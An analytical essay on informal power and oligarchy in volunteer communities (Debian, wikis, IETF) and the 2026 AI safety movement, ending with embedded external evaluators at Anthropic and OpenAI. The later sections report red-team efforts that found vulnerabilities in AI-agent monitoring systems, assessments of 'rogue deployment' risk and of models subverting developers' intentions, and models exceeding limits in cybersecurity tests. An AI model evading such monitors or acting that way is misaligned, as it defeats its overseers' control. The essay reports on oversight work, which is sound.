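Robert Michels would have expected Freeman's remedies to fail too. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, which believed in democracy and had plenty of elected offices. On his account, thousands of members cannot deliberate on every question, so they choose delegates, who become full-time officials. These officials learn to negotiate and speak in public, and they control the funds, the party newspaper and the agenda. Most members are too busy or too grateful to oppose them. Officials who started out as workers do not want to return to the factory, so they come to care more about preserving the organisation than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. He thought that members who elect their leaders know who those leaders are but can rarely remove them,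 because a challenger needs skills and publicity that the leaders already have.

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America, had two lasting internal parties, and its leaders regularly lost elections. Local branches had existed before the international union and kept much of their independence. Printers earned good wages, so an official who lost office could return to the trade without losing much income or status. Many also worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams where they could discuss union politics outside the leadership's control.

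Those clubs were informal networks, and they helped members remove officials. This is consistent with Freeman's view that a formally structured group with two or more rival circles of friends was often the healthiest kind, because the circles had to compete for the other members' support. The printers' union suggests that offices and friendships can restrain each other if there is more than one circle of friends and a real vote. But Lipset, Trow and Coleman expected these conditions to be rare, and one union cannot show how often Michels is wrong.

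### Debian

Online communities provide better evidence, because many began with few offices and kept detailed records. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) covers the first 13 years of Debian, a free operating system written by volunteers in more than 40 countries. The study draws on 48 interviews, 34 election platforms and 17,317 messages from the project's mailing list.

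Debian started in 1993 with no formal rules. Its founder made decisions after listening to contributors. When he left in 1996, he handed the project to a trusted lieutenant without a vote. The new leader called himself president and launched several organisational projects, which many members resented. He proposed an elected board to share the burden, but developers persuaded him to withdraw from the election.

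His successor led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. Under it, the leader serves a one-year term, must follow the developers' consensus, and must obey the same rules as everyone else. Developers can overrule or recall the leader by vote. A separate committee settles technical disputes and needs a three-quarters majority to overrule an individual developer.

These rules closely resemble Freeman's principles, and they seem to have worked. Debian had nine leaders in 13 years. In 2006 dissatisfied developers tried to recall the leader through the formal procedure and lost, whereas the members who had turned against the second leader had no such procedure. Members had written the constitution to limit the leader, but their wishes changed, and they never elected a candidate who promised to be hands-off. The average share of a candidate's platform devoted to organisational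 matters rose from 37% in 1999 to 73% in 2006. Election turnout fell from 51–60% in the early years to 43% later, as Michels would have predicted.

Debian is a poor test of how often such rules succeed, because O'Mahony and Ferraro chose it partly for its record of changing leaders. The rules also did not prevent quarrels. Mateos-Garcia and Steinmueller write in *The institutions of open source software* that the institutions that helped Debian grow also gave rise to conflicts, including over the community's purpose.

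Personal acquaintance still mattered under Debian's constitution. Debian's developers confirm one another's identity by meeting in person and signing each other's cryptographic keys, so the project has an unusually good record of who has met whom. O'Mahony and Ferraro used this record to study 815 developers in 2003. Leadership team members had met an average of 43.1 other developers, compared with 9.2 for the average developer. They maintained about as many software packages as others (10.9 against 9.3), though far more users had installed theirs. Each additional developer someone had met was associated with roughly 6% higher odds of being on the team, after controlling for location, length of service and technical contributions.

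The leadership team made up only about 1% of the 815, or about eight people, so one or two unusual careers could have changed the result considerably. Some leaders held posts with no fixed term and may have met so many developers because of their work. Developers disagreed about whether friendship should count. One leader, who promised to raise money for travel, said "future interactions are just different once you have gotten drunk with someone." A candidate in 2004 argued that Debian should judge merit by contributions to the project and ignore relationships formed offline.

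### Hundreds of wikis

In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Shaw and Hill avoided the problem of choosing one famous community by studying 683 wikis, which are websites that their readers can edit. They ranked the 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia by number of contributors, took the top 1%, and removed those with corrupted data. Most covered subjects such as video games and television. The data included every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

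A wiki's administrators can delete pages and block users, and a wiki can appoint as many of them as it likes. If Michels was right, a growing wiki should become less likely to add administrators, and its existing ones should do more of the work on its policy pages and more often undo experienced contributors' edits. Shaw and Hill tested each prediction with a statistical model that controlled for a wiki's age, activity and existing number of administrators.

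All three predictions held on average. Each time the number of contributors doubled, the odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator in a given week fell by about 14% (an odds ratio of 0.81 for each increase by a factor of about 2.7). Seattle Wiki, for instance, gained contributors steadily until 2010 but appointed no administrators after late 2005.

The other two effects were very small. For a typical wiki, growth changed administrators' weekly activity by only a fraction of an edit, and Shaw and Hill acknowledge that members might not notice. And an administrator who undoes an experienced contributor's edit may be correcting a mistake. The decline in new appointments is therefore the best evidence that a founding group held on to its position, but that decline is an average across wikis. In a shorter version of the study, Shaw and Hill noted that some wikis remained more democratic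 than others, and they could not yet say why.

These results support Michels more than Freeman, because the people who became entrenched held formal posts. Debian may have turned out differently because its leader had to win an election every year, while most wikis had no such rule for administrators. Whether members can regularly replace officeholders may matter more than how many offices a community has. The evidence on open source software as a whole remains mixed, and *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) still treated whether it is susceptible to conventional power structures as an open question.

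### The internet's standards engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has no formal membership and prefers not to vote. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early designers, said that its engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". A working group discusses a proposal until it has dealt with every serious objection. People at a meeting may hum to show support, and the chair judges whether the group has reached rough consensus. The chair can find consensus over objections, provided the group has properly considered the reasons for them. A large majority is not enough if nobody has answered a sound technical objection.

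This gives the chair a lot of discretion, but the IETF has more offices than Clark's slogan suggests. Area directors appoint the chairs, and a nominating committee selects the directors. The IETF picks the committee's voting members by lot from volunteers who have taken part in recent meetings. Participants can also appeal against decisions. Much of this structure came from a revolt in 1992, when the Internet Architecture Board, whose members the participants had not chosen, supported a replacement for the internet's basic protocol. The board backed down after engineers protested. The IETF then introduced the nominating committee and moved the power to approve standards away from the board. As at Debian, people who disliked formal authority created more of it after leaders they had not chosen went too far.

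Personal contact also helps people rise in the IETF. In *Brokerage, Boundary Spanning, and Leadership in Open Innovation Communities* (2007), Lee Fleming and David Waguespack found that future leaders first had to make strong technical contributions and then bring different parts of the community together. People who connected separate groups faced some distrust, which they could overcome by spending time with others in person. An engineer who could not afford to travel would therefore have been at a disadvantage, even with excellent code.

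### Who leads AI safety?

In 2026 a critic within the AI safety movement applied Freeman's argument to it. People had once looked to writers such as Peter Singer and William MacAskill for moral guidance on effective altruism, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky on AI. After Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud discredited some of the movement's leaders, nobody replaced them. The critic thought three informal centres of power had filled the gap, though none had asked for the role.

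One was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the critic said supplied more than half of the field's funding. Another was Anthropic. Its research topics became fashionable, its staff's forecasts that powerful AI would arrive soon spread through the field, and people gained standing by working there, or even more by turning down a job there. The third was Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California, that began as a group of friends sharing an office. Its circle included people from METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and seemed to many outsiders to decide which ideas and people the field took seriously. The critic had spent time inside and outside this circle, and had seen how much people learned by talking to the right person at lunch or on the way to the lift.

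The critic thought that most of these people deserved their reputations and gave honest advice, but objected, as Freeman's essay had, that the movement could not hold them to account and that the press would invent spokespeople for it. Jacob Coxon fits the second point well, since resigning from Anthropic won him a huge audience although no safety organisation had chosen him to represent it. The critic proposed an explicit, formal leadership for the movement.

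Readers raised several objections. One doubted that there was a single community to lead, since people who want to ban advanced AI disagree sharply with people who want to build it safely. Another cited the prophet Samuel's warning to the Israelites about what would happen if they insisted on having a king. A more sympathetic reader suggested elected representatives with a narrow mandate and short terms, and proposed using a survey to group members by opinion and giving each group a seat.

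Any such election would first need a list of voters. Debian could hold elections because it had a procedure for admitting developers and checking their identity. The AI safety movement has no membership list, and many people who work on the subject would refuse to be on one. If the existing funders and research centres drew up the list, they would be choosing the voters who were supposed to hold them to account.

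Outsiders can check some of the critic's claims. The funding share is the easiest to check because large foundations publish many of their grants, but the result depends heavily on what counts as funding. Suppose one foundation gives $60 million of the $100 million that donors spend on AI safety in a year, while companies and governments spend another $200 million on their own safety research. The foundation supplies 60% of donations but only 20% of total spending. The 60% figure matters more to a small charity, while the 20% figure matters more to a researcher who could also work for Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute. The critic did not show the calculation behind the figure of more than half.

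Anthropic's prestige is harder to measure, since researchers may follow its work simply because it is good. In an experiment, researchers could rate summaries of unpublished studies, with the name of the organization behind each study shown to a random half of them and hidden from the rest. If those who saw Anthropic's name rated the same work more highly, the company's reputation would explain part of its influence. For Constellation, a list of tenants would show who shares a building but not who influences whom. METR and Redwood both investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so members of this circle do get important work, but that could equally be because few groups have the necessary skills.

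### Funders and employers

If Freeman's account applies to AI safety, influence should move to whoever controls resources that others need. The inner circles she described controlled printing presses and mailing lists, and the comparable resources in AI safety are grants, salaries, computing power and access to unreleased models.

The history of funding supports this prediction. When Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in November 2022, groups that had counted on its grants needed money, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply. Open Philanthropy became more important to the field without anyone deciding that it should. METR's support from the Audacious Project shows that a well-known group can find large donors elsewhere, but a new group with an unfashionable idea has fewer options. But money does not automatically give a funder control over norms. Open Philanthropy gave ARC general support,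 with little visible sign that it influenced ARC's tests, and no funder stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

An employer can do more, because it can tell staff what to work on and decide which norms to adopt. This complicates the contrast between networks and offices. Anthropic's executives and a foundation's grant-makers hold no office in the AI safety movement, but their influence over it comes largely from the offices they hold in their own organisations. A movement with few offices of its own may end up being led by people who hold offices in related organisations.

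### Location and acquaintance

Freeman's argument also implies that access should depend on where people live and whom they know. The critic's account of conversations at Constellation is first-hand testimony, and the figures from Debian make it plausible. One would expect location to matter less than usual in Debian, because its members did nearly all their work online and many rarely met, whereas AI safety researchers in Berkeley can have lunch together every day.

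Nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI safety directly. Where a research centre gives desks or fellowships to its highest-ranked applicants, researchers could compare those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in ability. If the winners' proposals later appeared more often in company policies or grant-makers' priorities, acquaintance would be a likely reason. Better advice might also have improved the fellows' work, so the researchers would need to check whether independent reviewers rated it more highly.

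Without such a study, it is hard to tell how much of the influence of people at Constellation comes from being there. Talented people move to places where other talented people already work, and they would probably have had some influence wherever they lived.

### How long informal norms last

A movement without formal procedures might adopt and drop norms quickly, since it needs no vote to do either. Effective altruism provides some evidence for this. Openly identifying with the movement became awkward soon after Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light, though no committee told anyone to stop using the name. Members now joke that "EA" stands for "EA-adjacent".

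Other informal norms have lasted. Safety researchers have posted work on forums before peer review for well over a decade, despite frequent criticism. This fits Freeman's view that informal patterns persist because groups recruit people who fit in. Formal norms can also disappear quickly, as Anthropic's pause pledge and the NeurIPS impact statement did.

The prediction therefore doesn't hold in general. Norms that express what a group's members have in common seem to last without formal support, and norms that require a large sacrifice are fragile with or without it. Formal rules do make changes easier to notice. Anyone can read the changelog of Anthropic's policy, but there is no record of when people in the field stopped calling themselves effective altruists.

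### Money from share listings

The planned share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could make many of their employees rich enough to become important donors. The critic of informal leadership worried about what would happen if spending on AI safety charities tripled. If the main funder now gives 55% of the total and kept its giving constant, its share would fall to about 18%. The field would depend less on one foundation, but if most of the new money came from Anthropic's staff, it would depend more on people from one company. Those donors would disagree about many things, but few would want the company to fail while they still owned shares in it.

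In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht fears that donations meant to influence American AI policy will go to a handful of existing organisations. Donors need advocacy groups with experienced political staff, and few such groups exist. Those that receive money build connections and a track record, which help them raise more. Leicht worries that many independent donors could therefore end up funding one strategy.

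Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and strengthened the government's testing centre, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Leicht thought safety advocates had reasons to support this bargain and reasons to oppose it. The prominent safety groups rejected it outright, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. His more important point is that a politician with a new idea about AI safety may keep quiet if the few groups with money all punish the same departures from their position.

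Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of organisations, including some that disagree with the present ones. This resembles Levine's preference for many small groups over one large one, although Leicht's groups would have professional staff and political budgets. The critic preferred more grant-making staff and a formal leadership. Leicht's plan would do more to preserve disagreement, while a formal leadership would make it clearer whom to blame when money is badly spent. Neither would give members of the movement a say unless donors agreed to be bound by other people's decisions, and people who have just become rich have little reason to agree to that.

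### Writing research norms into a code

A less ambitious reform is to write down the field's research standards without creating leaders. Navaie has proposed a code of eight principles for AI safety and alignment papers, including independent verification and a careful account of uncertainty. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers against each principle on a three-level scale. A separate four-level scale would set out how much researchers should disclose when openness could reveal dangerous information or a company's secrets. The code is meant to make safety claims easy for outsiders to inspect and challenge, not to certify that any AI system is safe.

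Navaie tested the scale on eight published papers. The scores agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance). This indicates that people can apply the scale consistently, but not that it would improve research. Papers in every area scored close to zero on the principle about uncertainty. They seldom listed their uncertainties systematically or put a number on the remaining risk.

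Freeman would probably have approved of the general idea of a published code. Newcomers who have never been to Berkeley could read it to learn what the field expects of them, instead of picking it up from friends, and could cite it when a well-connected researcher's work fell short.

But a code needs somebody to apply it. Navaie recognises that a research group that adopts demanding standards alone may fall behind others, so he looks to institutions to get the code adopted. The quickest way would be for the largest funders to require it of everyone they support, much as NeurIPS's chairs required impact statements. The organisations that already had the most informal power would then be enforcing written rules. The code also includes a procedure for deciding when information is too dangerous to publish. Whoever ran that procedure could delay or withhold other people's findings. This would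 be a new office, and researchers would want to know who appointed its holder and how they could remove that person.

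## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: independence and accountability

In the autumn of 2026, a few members of the AI safety network took on work that governments usually give to officials. They worked inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as staff, and examined how the companies were controlling their own models. People disagree about whether a body that grew out of an informal network can do the work of an office. Supporters of the office view would expect a company to tolerate such inspectors only while it finds them useful. Supporters of the network view would say that an inspection is worth little unless the inspectors understand what they are inspecting, whoever appoints them. People who believe in a single elite would see the arrangement as former colleagues assessing one another's work.

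### METR's route into the companies

METR, the evaluator with the closest access, grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and was founded by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, a report by the Argentine outlet El Destape. On 19 September 2023, METR announced that it planned to leave ARC, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic published its first scaling policy the same day.

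METR at first discouraged people from thinking it audited AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats METR's statements that it had only piloted informal procedures and did not yet have formal access arrangements. ARC had also warned that it could not reliably judge OpenAI's released version of GPT-4 unless it tested that version and trained it further itself.

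METR's access then grew one project at a time. From October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic had shown METR for an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

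METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside several companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote the report but needed the companies' approval to disclose unpublished facts.

That summer METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator checked the fixes. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.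 OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose independently.

### Anthropic's agreement of October 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed evaluators with "employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents", as quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The essay left open who would pay the evaluators and what they could publish, and these became the main subjects of bargaining. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

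Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. NDTV reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

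Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six METR employees work apart from their colleagues, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This fits METR's existing practice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a closed group within the organisation.

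Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers, and METR was the only evaluator in that tier when Anthropic announced the scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

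SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. In 2024, a SecureBio staff member commented on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, hoping that the US government would require companies to let groups like SecureBio test models before release. Without such a requirement, the commenter expected each company to decide for itself. Two years later, companies were still deciding for themselves, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

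### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

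- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong evaluations do not draw out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

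Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The Geek, a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI can also limit Apollo's access for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish something important it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This is a reasonable safeguard against gossip and misunderstanding. But some problems, such as pressure to approve a model quickly, may leave little evidence apart from what employees say. In those cases OpenAI would decide whether the public learned the details,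 although readers would still learn something from a reported refusal.

If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes several critics of the programme, including Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

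These limits became more contentious when OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders.

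### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its scheme to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks, which know more about their own risks than any outsider does. It admitted that the parallel was imperfect. The table uses American national banks as the example.

| | Federal bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A federal regulator | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with each assessor's agreement |
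| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR; Apollo normally charges the company it evaluates |
| What they can demand | The bank's records, and answers from its officers under oath | What the agreement allows | What each agreement allows for a particular assessment |
| Who can end access | The regulator | Either party, subject to their contract | Either party, subject to their contract; Apollo's project lasts four months |
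| What they can publish | Very little about an examination, though most formal orders are public | Findings, with redactions that METR can dispute publicly | For Apollo, two reports with redactions, and limits on using staff conversations |
| What follows a bad finding | The regulator can order changes, fine the bank or remove its managers | Anthropic decides, unless a government steps in | OpenAI decides, unless a government steps in |

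Banks pay for their own examiners, so an inspection can still be sound when the inspected company funds it. A bank cannot refuse to pay because it dislikes a finding, although it can sometimes switch regulators by changing its type of licence. However, an AI company that pays an evaluator voluntarily can hire a more agreeable one next time.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can tell the public what it found. Bank examination reports are secret, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. Examiners can make a bank respond without publicity, but METR has few other ways to put pressure on a company. If Anthropic ignored a warning, METR could publish it and hope that customers, employees or legislators would act.

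Legal power doesn't guarantee a good result either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The supervisors had found many of the problems and had the authority to require changes, but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

### Social ties, small teams and consent

Critics of METR point first to its ties with the companies it assesses. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, once sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An evaluator may find it hard to accuse former colleagues of carelessness, particularly those they might want to work with again.

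The beliefs that evaluators share with company staff may matter more than their friendships. METR's mission is based on the possibility that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, which Anthropic's leaders also take seriously. All four of OpenAI's first agreements also concern alignment and safeguards. An evaluator from the AI ethics community might instead have asked for evidence on discrimination or privacy. Evaluators could therefore report their findings honestly and still leave some harms unexamined, because they and the companies agree on which questions matter.

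In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends financially on Dustin Moskovitz, whose Anthropic shares help fund the foundations that Bass says support METR. Protos reported the allegation without evaluating whether it was true. It cited a Forbes estimate that the shares Moskovitz donated could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz said that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

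The allegation is weak evidence of bias. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, appears on METR's published list of supporters, though the list is incomplete. METR has also publicly reported flaws in Anthropic's monitoring, which does not fit the claim that METR's reviews are suspiciously kind. But Bass identified a weakness in rules that cover only direct payments from AI companies. A donor with a large stake in a company has an interest in its reputation, and readers of an evaluation would want to know about that interest.

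Team size is a simpler problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. Apollo's project amounts to two years of one person's work at a company with about 4,500 employees.

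A small team can find serious flaws, as METR and Redwood did with two people in three weeks. But if such a team finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has one document revealing a serious danger, and the evaluators have time to read a randomly chosen tenth of the documents. If they find nothing, the chance that the document exists falls only to about 18%. Evaluators can do better by choosing where to look, so it matters whether they can talk freely to the employees who know where the problems are.

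Finally, the companies had consented to the evaluations and could withdraw that consent. They chose the evaluators and negotiated the scope, and no law obliged them to renew an agreement after an embarrassing report. An evaluator that knows this may soften a criticism to keep its access, even if no one asks it to, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

### The evaluators' defence

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that few people know how to do the work and many of them learned it at AI companies. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would have excluded METR's founder, along with people who know how a training run can go wrong and where a company might keep the evidence. Banks and accountancy firms manage the same difficulty with waiting periods and rules on conflicts of interest.

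Evaluators have adopted such rules, but they disagree about money. METR refuses money from AI companies and also donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". That rule will exclude much of the new wealth from the planned share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR can afford this for now because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on free use of the companies' models. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR does not quite meet that standard if it is read strictly.

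Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, because it hopes evaluation will become an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from those companies, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular conclusion, but they do less to stop an evaluator from trying to please a company to win the next contract. METR avoids that problem by relying on donors, although donors have interests of their own.

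Accenture has much closer commercial ties. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. David Sacks's proposal to replace non-profits with professional auditors could therefore replace the non-profits' ties with closer commercial ones.

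METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. Readers can then discount a finding, but they can't know by how much. The right to publish is a stronger defence because it lets outsiders judge the work. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic could not check the redacted evidence, but they knew how much they were taking on trust because METR had disclosed the redactions.

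Boise State Public Radio reports that evaluators' work has raised public awareness, and that a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development worried people in the field and added to calls for regulation. As of December 2026, however, no embedded evaluator was publicly known to have made a company stop a training run or withhold a model it wanted to release.

### Competence, independence and authority

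In the dispute over embedded evaluators, people conflate competence, independence and authority, although an evaluator can have any one without the others. Competence is the ability to find out whether a danger exists. Independence is freedom from pressures that might distort what the evaluator looks for or reports. Authority is the right to obtain evidence the company would prefer to withhold, and to make the company act on the result.

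The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has competence and independence but little authority. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

Authority is the easiest of the three for a statute to supply. A law could require companies to admit evaluators, give them documents and let them interview staff in private. It could also protect employees who answer evaluators' questions and require a company to delay a release until it has dealt with a serious finding. The European Commission already has some of these powers, and METR advises its AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR, which is part of the safety network, can therefore supply knowledge to an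 office with legal powers.

A statute could make evaluators partly independent by having a regulator choose them, pay them from a compulsory levy and ban them from selling other services to the company they evaluate. American law has restricted auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit since 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. A statute could not stop evaluators from sharing assumptions with the people they assess, but a regulator could appoint groups with different assumptions and publish their disagreements. Evaluators who hold an official post can also still face social pressure. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, found in a report commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

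Competence is the hardest to create by law, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from tests about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of interacting agents. Evaluators also make mistakes. OpenAI has disclosed that models went beyond their intended limits during cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners.

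Legislators can pay for research and training, and they can require companies to grant access that makes existing experts more effective. They can also adopt standards that experts have written. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one candidate, a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" from AVERI, an institute founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. A law could require the largest developers to reach a given level, but its requirements would come largely from the same network that supplies the evaluators.

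Greater authority might also reduce evaluators' freedom to publish. Anthropic can let METR publish without a veto partly because it has withheld its model architecture and customer data from METR. A company that had to hand over everything would have a strong case for secrecy, and legislators might well accept it, as they did for banks. The public could then learn less from inspectors, even though the inspectors would know more.
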